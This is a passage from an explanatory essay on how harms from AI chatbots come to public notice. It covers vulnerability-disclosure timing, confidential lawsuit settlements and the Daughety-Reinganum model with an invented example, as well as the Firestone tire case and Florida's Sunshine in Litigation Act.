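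A better method is to measure from when the finder first tells the company and to count every report. Project Zero's tracking page comes close. Since the change that Willis introduced, the team lists each report before anyone knows whether the vendor will fix the flaw, so unfixed reports stay in the count. According to Project Zero, half of the reports from 2026 that vendors had resolved by November 3 took 42 days or less. That figure makes vendors look faster than they are, because it leaves out 44 newer reports that were still open and within their deadlines, some of which will turn out to be slow.

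AI developers could publish a similar list without revealing any prompts. Outsiders could then compare reports that became public with those that stayed private over the same number of days.

### Settlements that tell nobody

A lawsuit can end without the company fixing the problem or the public learning what the plaintiff found. In a confidential settlement, the company pays and the injured person promises not to discuss the terms. Sometimes the promise also covers the facts of the case and the documents from discovery. The families who settled with Character.AI and Google had already filed public complaints, so other parents could read their allegations. If a family settles before filing, there may be no public record of the claim.

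Companies have reasons to keep settlements secret besides hiding a danger. Publicizing the amount encourages weak claims, and a family may want privacy as much as the company does. The company may also pay more for silence, which helps the person who was hurt. But the secrecy harms later users, who have no part in the negotiation.

The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum studied this problem in *Secrecy and Safety* (2005). In their model, a company sells a product over two periods. It learns how safe the product is from the first customers' injuries and lawsuits, then decides whether to keep selling it or pay to develop a replacement. If settlements are open, the next customers learn about the danger and will pay less for a risky product. Confidential settlements leave customers unable to tell a risky product from a safe one, and make it harder for later plaintiffs to prove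 their cases because they don't know about the earlier ones.

Secrecy can change the company's decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company has learned that its companion app is risky. A replacement would cost $6 million to develop and would probably be of average safety.

| What the company does | Revenue | Cost of lawsuits | Development | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open settlements:** keeps the risky app | $12 million | $5 million | $0 | $7 million |
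| **Open settlements:** replaces it | $20 million | $3 million | $6 million | $11 million |
| **Confidential settlements:** keeps the risky app | $17 million | $4 million | $0 | $13 million |
| **Confidential settlements:** replaces it | $17 million | $3 million | $6 million | $8 million |

The company replaces the app if settlements are open, because customers would avoid the old one. If settlements are confidential, it keeps the old app and is $5 million better off than if it had replaced it. Daughety and Reinganum found that secrecy lowers average product safety for this reason.

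They also found that secrecy costs the company money, because customers who know that settlements may be secret become suspicious of every product, including safe ones. In the example, customers pay $17 million for the app whether or not it is safe. A company that expects to make a safe product might therefore prefer to promise openness if it could cheaply prove it was keeping that promise, for instance by hiring an outside auditor.

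This part of the argument is less convincing for chatbots. It assumes that customers wonder what secret settlements might be hiding and change their behavior. Many people use chatbots for free, and a 13-year-old choosing a companion app is unlikely to think about its maker's legal history. If users aren't suspicious, secrecy doesn't hurt the company's business, and the company has little reason to give it up. Chatbots fit the rest of the model better, since one flaw can injure many people over time and the company sees the pattern first.

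Secrecy has hidden physical dangers for years. During the 1990s, Firestone settled lawsuits over tires that lost their tread on Ford Explorers, often on terms that kept its documents from the public. Some plaintiffs' lawyers had seen the pattern by 1996. Keith Bradsher reported in the New York Times in 2001 that they did not tell federal regulators, partly because an investigation that found no defect could have hurt their cases. By his count, 190 people died in the four years before Firestone recalled 6.5 million tires in August 2000. The case is evidence against both settling in secret and waiting to warn anyone, although nobody can know how quickly regulators would have acted on an earlier warning.

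Some states limit what parties can keep secret in a settlement. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act, passed in 1990, prevents courts from concealing information about a public hazard, which includes a product that has injured people and is likely to do so again. It also makes private agreements to conceal such a hazard unenforceable. The law exempts trade secrets that aren't relevant to the hazard, and a company might argue that a chatbot's conversation isn't a product.

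Families can also negotiate over what stays secret. A settlement could keep the payment and the child's name confidential while leaving the parents free to describe the chatbot's behavior, send the conversation to other developers and report it to an attorney general. It could also require a specific change to the product, with a deadline and an independent test. The company might offer less money if the settlement includes these terms, and a family with medical bills may not be able to refuse a larger offer without them.
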